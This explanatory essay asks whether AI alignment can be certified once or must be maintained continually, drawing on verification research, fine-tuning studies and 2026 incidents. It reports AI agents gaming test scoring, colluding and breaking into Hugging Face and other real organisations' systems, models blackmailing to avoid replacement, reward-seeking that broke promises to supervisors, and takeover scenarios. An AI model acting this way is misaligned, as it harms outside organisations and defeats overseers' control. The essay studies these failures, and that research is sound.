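The sentence filter accounted for 1,080 of the tasks, nearly a third, and VGGNet-16 for 18. The vision transformers are so small because their designers cut the number of layers to make verification feasible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that these transformers label only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata: Towards the Verification of Large Language Models* (2026) still treats such verification as a goal.

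Of these, the sentence filter is the closest to chatbot safety. One version is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers generated many rewordings of one such question, and a separate language model turned each into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers treated each list as a point and drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The tools then had to prove that the filter classifies every point in the box the same way. Such a proof guarantees the result for infinitely many points. But a user may ask the question in a way that falls outside the box, and nobody has proved anything about the language model that produces the numbers.

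Developers can train networks to make proofs about them easier, though this has drawbacks. One image classifier trained this way labelled 84 per cent of its test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the pictures, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct if no colour value changed by more than 2/255. Across six such classifiers, about 5 per cent of 60,000 proof attempts reached the 1,000-second time limit.

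Verification tools also have bugs. The organisers of the 2026 competition counted 94 results from one well-known tool as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. For some tasks, the organisers already know that a counterexample exists, and they check whether any tool claims to prove that there is none. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

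They also describe a problem with treating a frozen model as one fixed function. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and different software may round differently. A counterexample close to the limit can therefore be valid on one computer and invalid on another. Strictly speaking, the fixed function belongs to the weights together with the software and hardware that run them. Rounding hardly matters if a proof leaves a comfortable margin, but a careful theorem would have to specify how much rounding it allows for.

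### From outputs to outcomes

Even a perfect proof about the collision-avoidance networks would cover only the advice they give. Whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision depends on how both aircraft move, which is outside the network. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part approach to getting guarantees about an AI's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier may give a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

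They rank the possible versions of each part. Level 0 for world models means having none, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. For verifiers, level 1 is ad hoc testing and level 10 is a proof short enough for a person to read. Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 count as providing strong guarantees, so a developer who relies on benchmarks and red-teaming has not provided a strong guarantee.

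Some proposed examples of guaranteed safety are modest, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Others, such as a driverless car, are closer to the open-ended uses that people worry about. The car would have a detailed rulebook for the situations in its world model and a smaller set of core rules for everything else. It would also carry monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup if they don't. So the plan for guaranteed safety includes a fair amount of continual adjustment, though a machine does it.

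A footnote in the paper shows how heavily the guarantee depends on the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and somebody has proved that the AI is safe for n steps according to the model. The probability that it is safe in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this gives 99 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000, even if the proof contains no errors.

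Großmann objects that the relevant facts may not exist yet. He imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless, but then a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction. The same help is now dangerous, and a world model written beforehand could not have included the pathogen.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which they at least write down. They also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This last argument seems weak, because an AI could plan one successful attack with a model much too crude to rule out every other attack.

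Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme along these lines under Dalrymple. World models still seem to be the least developed part. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) uses the word "vision" for learned models that people can also analyse formally, though it points to early successes, including models whose error researchers can measure. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and warns that accurate predictions do not make a system safe, because errors can also enter through its memory, planning or how it carries out its plans.

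### Who writes the specification?

Writing proofs has become much easier. Two people had the AI coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. AI models can also write long mathematical proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

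This should make many more properties worth proving, particularly those of the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that controls which files the model may open. It does not help much if the shortest proof is astronomically long, and people still have to decide what to prove.

People can easily specify the wrong property, even for a small network with one job, as happened in the collision-avoidance study. The specification required that when the other aircraft was far away, "clear of conflict" should never be the network's lowest-ranked option. The program found that 35 of the 36 networks it checked broke this rule. The researchers investigated and decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, because they had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, which the rule had not allowed for. A proof tool can therefore help people discover that a specification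 is wrong, but someone who understands aircraft has to judge whether it is.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as AI systems become more general. They consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user and the world. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but checking compliance would then require finding out what the chatbot believes.

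Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, thinks the task is hopeless for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. His former colleagues at an engineering firm built a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could write down exactly what each part had to do, such as report a measurement every so many milliseconds with noise no higher than a set limit.

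He contrasts this with an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how he should run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Such an AGI would be valuable precisely because nobody could tell it in advance what to do.

Byrnes argues that specifying only what the AGI must *not* do, such as break the law, would not solve the problem. If the AGI follows the letter of a list of prohibitions, it will find loopholes, however long the list. If it follows the spirit, the list might as well contain the single item "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to guarantee that an AGI will obey that either.

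One commenter on the post argues for narrower guarantees, such as a 99.99 per cent success rate against certain kinds of hacking. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at speeds below 10 kilometres an hour. He grants that such a guarantee is better than nothing, but says people will eventually want to drive fast in cold rain. Another commenter recommends Leveson's approach of specifying the hazards and leaving the rest of the system's behaviour unspecified.

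Byrnes is convincing about complete specifications, but his dilemma applies mainly to rules that the AI has to interpret. A bank can require two employees to approve any payment above £10,000, and its payment software can enforce this however the AI interprets the rule. Engineers could specify this requirement exactly and prove that the software enforces it. The guarantee is narrow, because the AI might still persuade two employees to approve a foolish payment, but it doesn't require anyone to know how to run a successful company.

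Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, makes a more mathematical case for concentrating on narrow targets. He finds that when there are very many possible tasks and only finitely many samples, people will always miss some rare situations in which the AI scores well while doing serious damage. He concludes that overseers should focus on the situations that matter most for safety rather than spread their attention evenly. His post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* proposes *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, as a target for which formal guarantees are possible.

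### Does it help that the model holds still?

A frozen model only partly meets Hollnagel's conditions for a tractable system. It does not change, and anyone with the file can read every weight, so in one sense a complete description already exists. But that description runs to billions of numbers, and nobody knows the principles by which they produce a particular answer. Researchers could in theory study a frozen model for fifty years, but its developer would have replaced it many times by then.

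*Interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, was supposed to supply the missing principles. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from the goal of explaining networks completely and would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its product monitors on such translations, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

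Some proofs do not require this kind of understanding. α,β-CROWN, for example, can prove properties of an image classifier without anyone knowing how the classifier recognises a cat. But specifications about what a model believes or wants do require it, because somebody has to identify which numbers inside the model amount to a belief. Until researchers can do that, the most interesting claims about alignment will be too imprecise to prove. For now, interpretability also contributes more to monitoring models than to settling their properties in advance.

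### What a model never learned

Suppose a bank chooses a password of twenty random letters the day after a model's training ends. The model contains no information about the password, so its chance of guessing it in one try is about 1 in 2 × 10²⁸. We can be sure of this without inspecting the weights, and it remains true as long as the model stays frozen and nobody gives it the password.

Developers would like to say something similar about dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by further training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this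 more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

This is impressive because a safeguard added afterwards usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas these models had much less of it. But they could still use the dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. A filter also misses some documents, and a more capable model might work out the missing facts from harmless ones. If the developer's records are accurate, they can establish that a model never saw certain documents, but not that it is unable to help with what those documents describe.

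Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. Instructions for growing a particular pathogen appear in a limited number of documents, but a model could learn how to lie from almost any novel.

Whether people can settle a claim for good seems to depend mostly on whether they can state it exactly in terms of the model's inputs, outputs and training data.

| Property | Can people settle it for a frozen model? | Reason or condition |
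|---|---|---|
| f stays between 0 and 2 for inputs between 0 and 1 | Settled | The proof covers every such input |
| g never exceeds 2 | Settled | The designer built the limit in |
| A collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" in a stated situation | Settled on conditions | The verifier has no relevant bug, and rounding does not change the result |
| An image classifier keeps its label after small changes to a picture | Settled on conditions | The proof covers only the pictures checked and the stated size of change |
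| A filter recognises rewordings of a question | Settled on conditions | The rewording falls inside the box that the proof covers |
| A model never saw certain documents in training | Settled on conditions | The developer's records are complete and accurate |
| A model cannot help anyone to make a pathogen | Not at model level | Users and tools can supply what the model lacks |
| Aircraft that follow the network's advice do not collide | Not at model level | The proof also needs a correct model of the aircraft and their surroundings |
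| A chatbot never gives advice that does harm | Not at model level | Harm depends on the user and on later events |
| An AGI that runs a company always acts as people would want | Not at model level | Nobody can write the specification in advance |

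## What can undo a result that held when it was tested?

A theorem about a frozen model stays true, but after a test people usually train the model further, connect it to new tools and other models, or change their minds about how it should behave. Any of these changes can make a good result out of date, sometimes without anyone noticing.

### The model changes

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little more on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. A law firm might fine-tune a chatbot on its old contracts. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a small number of examples designed to do damage can weaken a model's *safety training*, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) recounts that ordinary collections of instructions and answers, used with no harmful intent, could weaken it too.

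*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations researchers have given for why later training can undo safety training. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or only a small fraction of the weights, so later training easily disturbs it. A model may also tend to revert to what it learned in its original training, which used much more text.

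The developer's tests are still accurate for the model it released, but training on contracts has changed the weights of the version the law firm now uses. Nobody at the firm had any reason to check whether that version would still refuse requests for help with poisoning someone.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on one narrow task, writing code with security holes without telling the user. The models then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humanity. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The models had apparently learned something more general than how to write insecure code. This makes retesting harder, because someone who has changed how a model writes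 code will probably test its code and not its answers on unrelated subjects.

Developers have even less control over *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that these models' safeguards are much easier to remove, partly because users can undo the safety training. Großmann cites Dev and colleagues (2026), who found that removing this training is easier than making the models more capable in biology. If so, tests of what an open-weight model can do should stay informative for longer than tests of what it will agree to do.

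People can also repair a model after fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) surveys methods such as adding a "safety vector" to the weights, transplanting some of the model's units, and giving it a brief extra round of safety training. Some repairs may leave a model refusing harmless requests. Each repair also produces a new set of weights, which somebody has to test.

A model's reasons for behaving well can change too, even during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that does what its developer wants and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*,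 compared versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run.

They wrote large sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained copies of each version on them. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

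| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding honesty | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding a finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The rate of broken promises in the other column more than doubles, although the middle column alone would suggest that training had made o3 more honest. The later version seems to have kept its promise mainly when it had learned that honesty would score well.

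Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions more often chose the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was stronger in some sets than in others. When the documents set users against the leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little during training.

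These versions of o3 came from a training run that OpenAI designed to improve the model's capabilities. They had not had any safety training, so this case doesn't show safety training wearing off. It does show that more training can change what a model responds to while its behaviour on some tests gets better.

### The surroundings change

An AI system's behavior can also change without any change to its weights. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an AI *agent*, a model that can act through software tools over many steps, managing the email of a user who had told it to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, its software condensed the conversation and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. A test with a short conversation would not have uncovered the problem.

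In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and each was supposed to work alone. Some were accidentally given impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and in the process discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

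About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack, including over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in those answers.

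Much of this was a failure of the system around the models. OpenAI had assumed that the agents were isolated, and it had given some of them impossible tasks. It had also had a warning on 4 July, when earlier agents caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, fixed one weakness and switched to a fresh copy of the software involved, which erased the earlier agents' messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the following afternoon new agents were communicating again.

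But the message board does not explain why the agents were willing to take part in the attack. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found a few that held back. One declined to take part, another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

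METR did not investigate how this behaviour arose in training, and it had to rely on one of OpenAI's own models to read most of the transcripts. Still, its account suggests that the willingness to cheat came from the models themselves, and that the system gave them the opportunity to do it together. A test of one agent might have found that willingness, but it could hardly have shown that some agents would risk failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

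Anthropic described four incidents of its own in an assessment published in September 2026. In each case, the company had told a Claude model that it was in a simulated hacking exercise with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet, and it broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic abandoned its July view that the first three incidents were closer to operational failures after rerunning parts of them with altered evidence. That view more or less blamed only the models' surroundings. A model that attacks a fictional company in a sealed exercise is doing what its developer asked, and on this explanation the same actions became harmful only because the company was real.

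The explanation fits Claude Opus 4.7 best. The model identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Claude Mythos 5 was more worrying. Its reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Making that evidence clearer did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

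An unreleased research model seemed to do better in its original run, where it stopped as soon as it identified its target as real. When researchers reran it from that point, it stopped in only about one run in twenty. If they had relied on the original run, they would have overestimated how often the model stops.

### Agents in groups

An agent's surroundings also change when it works with other agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups of agents on 12 tasks, using the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, for every agent.

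Ten of the tasks asked for a business proposal, such as a plan to make a regional bank more profitable. Shen and colleagues based them on real cases in which American regulators had acted against companies. One case led to a $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending. The other two tasks asked for software. One program had to recommend news articles, and the false articles tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

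An AI grader marked the proposals for business value and ethics, using the written principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. For the software, the researchers counted views, costs, false articles and missed cases of sepsis. On average, the groups did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones.

Because an AI grader might be mistaken, people also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a single agent or a group had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents an average of 0.72 for ethics and the groups 0.38. The AI grader's averages were 0.85 and 0.42. Single agents refused to write a proposal more often than groups did, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score. About 78 per cent of the gap remained when the researchers left the refusals out.

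The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a manager agent divided the work, so an agent assigned only to search the web or project revenue did not consider whether the plan was ethical. Second, agents with a broader view sometimes objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The scrub nurse who thought a swab was missing could make the surgeon listen by withholding the instruments, but these agents had nothing they could withhold from the others.

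Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5. This table gives the change in score, again on a scale from 0 to 1, when a group replaced a single agent:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
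| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The ethics gap nearly vanished for the proposals and the sepsis program, so a better model can make a group behave better. For the news program, Opus 4.5 scored higher on ethics than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a group, but the gap between the two settings stayed the same. Tests on single agents would not have shown whether the gap would close or persist. The gap was also mostly absent in two OpenAI models, though one already scored low on ethics alone and the other could not follow the instructions for working in a group. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results do not show how groups behave in general.

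### The target changes

A result can stop holding even if neither the model nor its surroundings change, because people may come to want something different. Großmann points out that views about gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed a great deal within a few decades. AI use may itself cause some changes in what people want, through the performative target shift he warns about.

A made-up example shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose people think, on average, that an assistant should take no more than 4 actions before asking permission, and a new assistant takes 12. The mismatch is 8. If each year of use moves public opinion a quarter of the way towards what the assistant already does, the mismatch after t years is

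8 × (3/4)ᵗ

After five years it is down to 1.9. The developer's annual survey would show alignment improving steadily, although nobody had changed the assistant.

It isn't clear that anything has gone wrong here. People may have learned from experience that the assistant deserves more freedom, much as passengers learned to trust lifts without an attendant, or they may just have got used to it. The survey can't show which, and Großmann does not measure how large such shifts are in practice. Opinion could also move the other way if the assistant annoyed people, and then a frozen model would become less aligned every year.

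Written standards also change, but on a known date. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The new version, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the basis for the others, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped many detailed rules about style, because it thinks more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

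The new document did not change any model's weights. A model that passed 95 per cent of a test based on the old document would still pass 95 per cent of that test, but nobody would know how well it matched the new document until somebody wrote a new test. For example, Shen and colleagues graded OpenAI's models against six criteria from an earlier Model Spec, including privacy and lawful conduct. Anyone who repeats their experiment now will have to decide whether those six are still the right ones.

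The practical difference may be small. Both versions presumably require a model to refuse to help with a murder, and most of what a model does in a day would probably satisfy either. But OpenAI's reason for the change means that it revised the standard partly in response to what the models had become able to do. Developers who keep making models more capable should therefore expect to keep revising their standards.

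### Did these models lose their alignment, or never have it?

Sheth and colleagues describe the general problem with a pair of inequalities. Let L(t) be the expected misalignment of what a system does at time t, as an observer estimates it, and let ε be the most that the observer will accept. A certificate of alignment fails if, for some later time t₂,

L(t₁) ≤ ε and L(t₂) > ε

This is a good definition of the failure, but it covers two different cases. An accountant who refuses for years to write false invoices and then starts writing them may have lost her honesty, or she may never have been honest and refused only while her manager was watching.

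It is often impossible to find out which happened with people, but it can be easier with a model, because the developer can keep the old version and put it in the new situation. Anthropic did roughly this. It simulated a misconfigured exercise like the one in the Mythos 5 incident, ran eight models through it, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. The rate was 21 per cent for Opus 4.6, 39 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 82 per cent for Mythos 5.

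These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and models that thought they were in a simulation were right. But the older models clearly had the tendency too. In their case, the change of surroundings exposed a weakness that Anthropic had never tested for, rather than undoing any good behaviour.

The same check gives a different result for fine-tuning. The original model still refuses the harmful request and the fine-tuned copy does not, so the further training must have made the difference. Requiring a well-aligned model to keep refusing after it is fine-tuned on a few contracts seems too strict, since enough training can turn any model into any other model of the same design. A change in the alignment target can also undo a result, because a model that matched the old target perfectly may not match the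 new one, even if it had no hidden flaw.

So the break-ins alone don't show that alignment can only ever be a process, because they are at least as good evidence that developers had not yet aligned these models very well. Some good properties have also lasted. For example, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning dangerous biology even under a good deal of further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this result as progress on tamper resistance, but adds that nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate the worst a model might do after realistic tampering.

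Trained habits can also be very persistent. Großmann cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. That is a problem for anyone trying to remove such behaviour, but it suggests that what models learn is not inevitably fragile. If developers could make honesty equally hard to remove, a law firm could worry much less about fine-tuning its chatbot.

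Further training can also improve a model. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. In its simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its eight ordinary models took part, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat for high scores attacked in 38 per cent of runs. The kind of training evidently matters more than whether training continues.

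Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *R²AI* that safety has to develop continually alongside capability. Their plan has the form of a mathematical induction, in which developers first verify that a system is within a stated safety margin, then make sure that each upgrade keeps it there. So although the plan treats safety as a continuing process, the process needs a state to preserve, and developers have to be able to tell whether the system is still in that state. Anthropic could not always do this with Mythos 5, where it later found more severe misalignment than its pre-release tests had indicated.

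## Can continual adjustment be enough if one failure may be final?

Continual adjustment keeps a system safe only if somebody notices each error in time to correct it. An air traffic controller has minutes to act when the gap between two aircraft starts to shrink, and a law firm whose fine-tuned chatbot starts giving nasty answers can go back to the old one. Some people who work on AI fear a failure that would leave nobody able to correct anything. If they are right, people may have to get at least one thing right the first time, with no chance to learn from a mistake.

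### No do-overs

Byrnes argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that developers can safely run some tests on an AGI, but can't safely run the most important one, which is to see how it behaves when it could take power irreversibly. He expects that AGIs will at some point be spreading around the world on their own and inventing new technologies, and will have that opportunity. They will have to behave well the first time they get it.

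Byrnes's former colleagues faced a small version of this problem. They could heat and irradiate their sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, but they could not send a trial version through the Sun's atmosphere. The package still worked. By Byrnes's account, engineers get such devices right by understanding them well enough to make numerical predictions of their behaviour, and by designing tests that produce many measurements instead of only a pass or a fail. If a device survives a vibration test but the readings differ from the prediction, the engineers know they have missed something. Byrnes considers such methods the bare minimum for getting a very new thing right the first time, and admits he does not know how anyone would apply them to an AGI's motives.

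Byrnes uses an analogy to argue that gradual progress in AI doesn't remove this problem, even if each model serves as a test for the next. Suppose physicists worry that a nuclear bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere. They could first test a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one two tenths as powerful, and so on. After nine tests without ignition, they would know that the nine smaller bombs were safe, but they would still be guessing about the full-sized one.

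Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that burning air would radiate energy away faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, so the fire could not spread. The calculation also covered bombs that nobody had built yet. Smaller tests can provide measurements for checking such a calculation, but they cannot replace it.

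The analogy fits some AI failures better than others. A small bomb does not give a warning by igniting a little of the atmosphere, but AI models have already misbehaved in many small ways, and developers can learn from that. They get this kind of warning only if a model misbehaves before it has much power, while they can still refuse to give it more. A model that behaved well in order to be given more power would provide no such warning.

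One commenter on the post points out that developers will be running a data centre full of AGIs, not just one. If 99.9 per cent are aligned, the task is to build a reliable institution from slightly unreliable members, which people have some experience of doing. That approach would help if the AGIs went wrong independently, but OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face together after finding one another on a message board.

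### When the first error is the last trial

Weick's field has been interested in final errors from the start. Roberts traces Rochlin's criterion that high reliability organisations avoid ordinary trial and error to a 1991 paper by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini. So a defender of continual adjustment can reply that aircraft carriers and nuclear plants have managed for decades without second chances, and ask what they relied on instead of trial and error.

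They relied partly on knowing the technology. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts wrote in 1987 that electrical utilities and air traffic controllers stressed long training, careful selection, stable teams and cumulative experience. The Navy had surprisingly little of this. Its crews were young, half the officers on a ship left every year, and crews had to rebuild their working environment from scratch about every eighteen months. But newcomers joined an operation that others already understood, and they practised it constantly.

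They also learned from things other than disasters. A chapter by Peter Madsen in the book that Roberts introduces lists four sources: an organisation's own experience, other organisations' experience, near misses and simulation. The last three let people learn about accidents without having one themselves.

But the Berkeley researchers arrived after a great deal of trial and error. Roberts says all three organisations took many years to reach the standard her group observed. In the mid-1930s, controllers tracked aircraft by pushing boat-shaped weights across maps, and had no direct radio link to the pilots. In 1954 the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 ruined a reactor, but the rest of the industry learned a lot from it before Diablo Canyon opened in 1985. An error could be the end of a crew, or even a company, but other people survived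 to learn from it. Nobody could do that after a worldwide loss of control to AI.

AI developers have some of the same resources, including, by now, many near misses to study. They do not always learn from them quickly, as OpenAI showed when it hastily restarted its hacking tests in July 2026.

Developers are arguably better placed than the Navy to rehearse failures. Transformer describes "model organisms", real models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to learn how easily it happens and which remedies work. Researchers can rerun these experiments thousands of times, while a carrier crew can't often practise with a real fire on the flight deck. The main drawback is that a model may detect that it is in a rehearsal.

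AI developers mostly lack a technology that they understand and that stays the same for long. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes from about ten hours' reading, observes that power plants, carriers and hospitals attempt roughly the same thing over and over, and that mistakes there usually show up soon. AI research is not like that. The post mentions a report that one hospital programme eliminated serious safety events over nine years, a result its author finds hard to believe. Even if it is true, nine years is a long time in AI, and the hospital kept treating the same kind of patient, while AI developers have to deal with new kinds of system every few months.

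Paul Schulman and Emery Roe, who also have a chapter in Roberts's book, distinguish several standards of reliability. Under one, events such as power cuts are inevitable, and a good organisation recovers from them quickly. Under another, events such as a release of radioactivity must never happen. Most chatbot failures so far are like power cuts. A developer could become very good at recovering from them and still have no experience of preventing a failure that must never happen.

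### Will developers get another try?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the AI safety groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, as engineers learn from a bridge that falls down, as long as no new model can suddenly overpower everyone. He thinks none will be able to, because new models require a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been very smooth. He told Transformer that he left his job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

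Leike has some evidence that developers can correct mistakes. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that in early 2025 several companies' new models cheated on tests or lied, and most would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. He wrote a worried memo to his colleagues at Anthropic. The company then made some extra training data to address the blackmail, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the behaviour almost vanished in its tests. By January 2026 Leike thought the memo was too pessimistic in hindsight.

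Later events in 2026 gave the memo more support. The remedy worked on the behaviour Anthropic had tested for, but during the summer Claude models did something different and broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found the problem, studied it and changed its training, which was still iteration of a sort. But the episode also illustrates that developers tend to correct the failures they have already noticed.

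David Dalrymple, who runs the British programme on guaranteed safety, became much more hopeful too. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress. Transformer points out that a 5 per cent chance could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

Several people who are fairly optimistic about today's models expect iteration to get harder once models are much smarter than humans. Leike says developers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what a model produces. Without that, he says, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Hubinger agrees that overseeing systems smarter than humans is the crucial problem, and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods work on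 it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has found simple methods of using AI to help oversee AI more effective than he expected, but thinks a lot will break down once models far exceed human ability.

Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends a lot on how hard people try to prevent it. He puts it at 7 per cent if governments coordinate internationally and invest heavily in safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks safe AI is possible, but only with regulation. He says companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from things like nuclear reactors. A company that made its models ten times safer every year would need six years to make them a million times safer.

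Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that iteration works on current models. They disagree about whether people will learn enough from these models before they make an error that can't be undone. That depends a good deal on how fast AI improves.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, is now very pessimistic on that question. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports lectures he gave in Toronto that November. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems with their own goals would run the world and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

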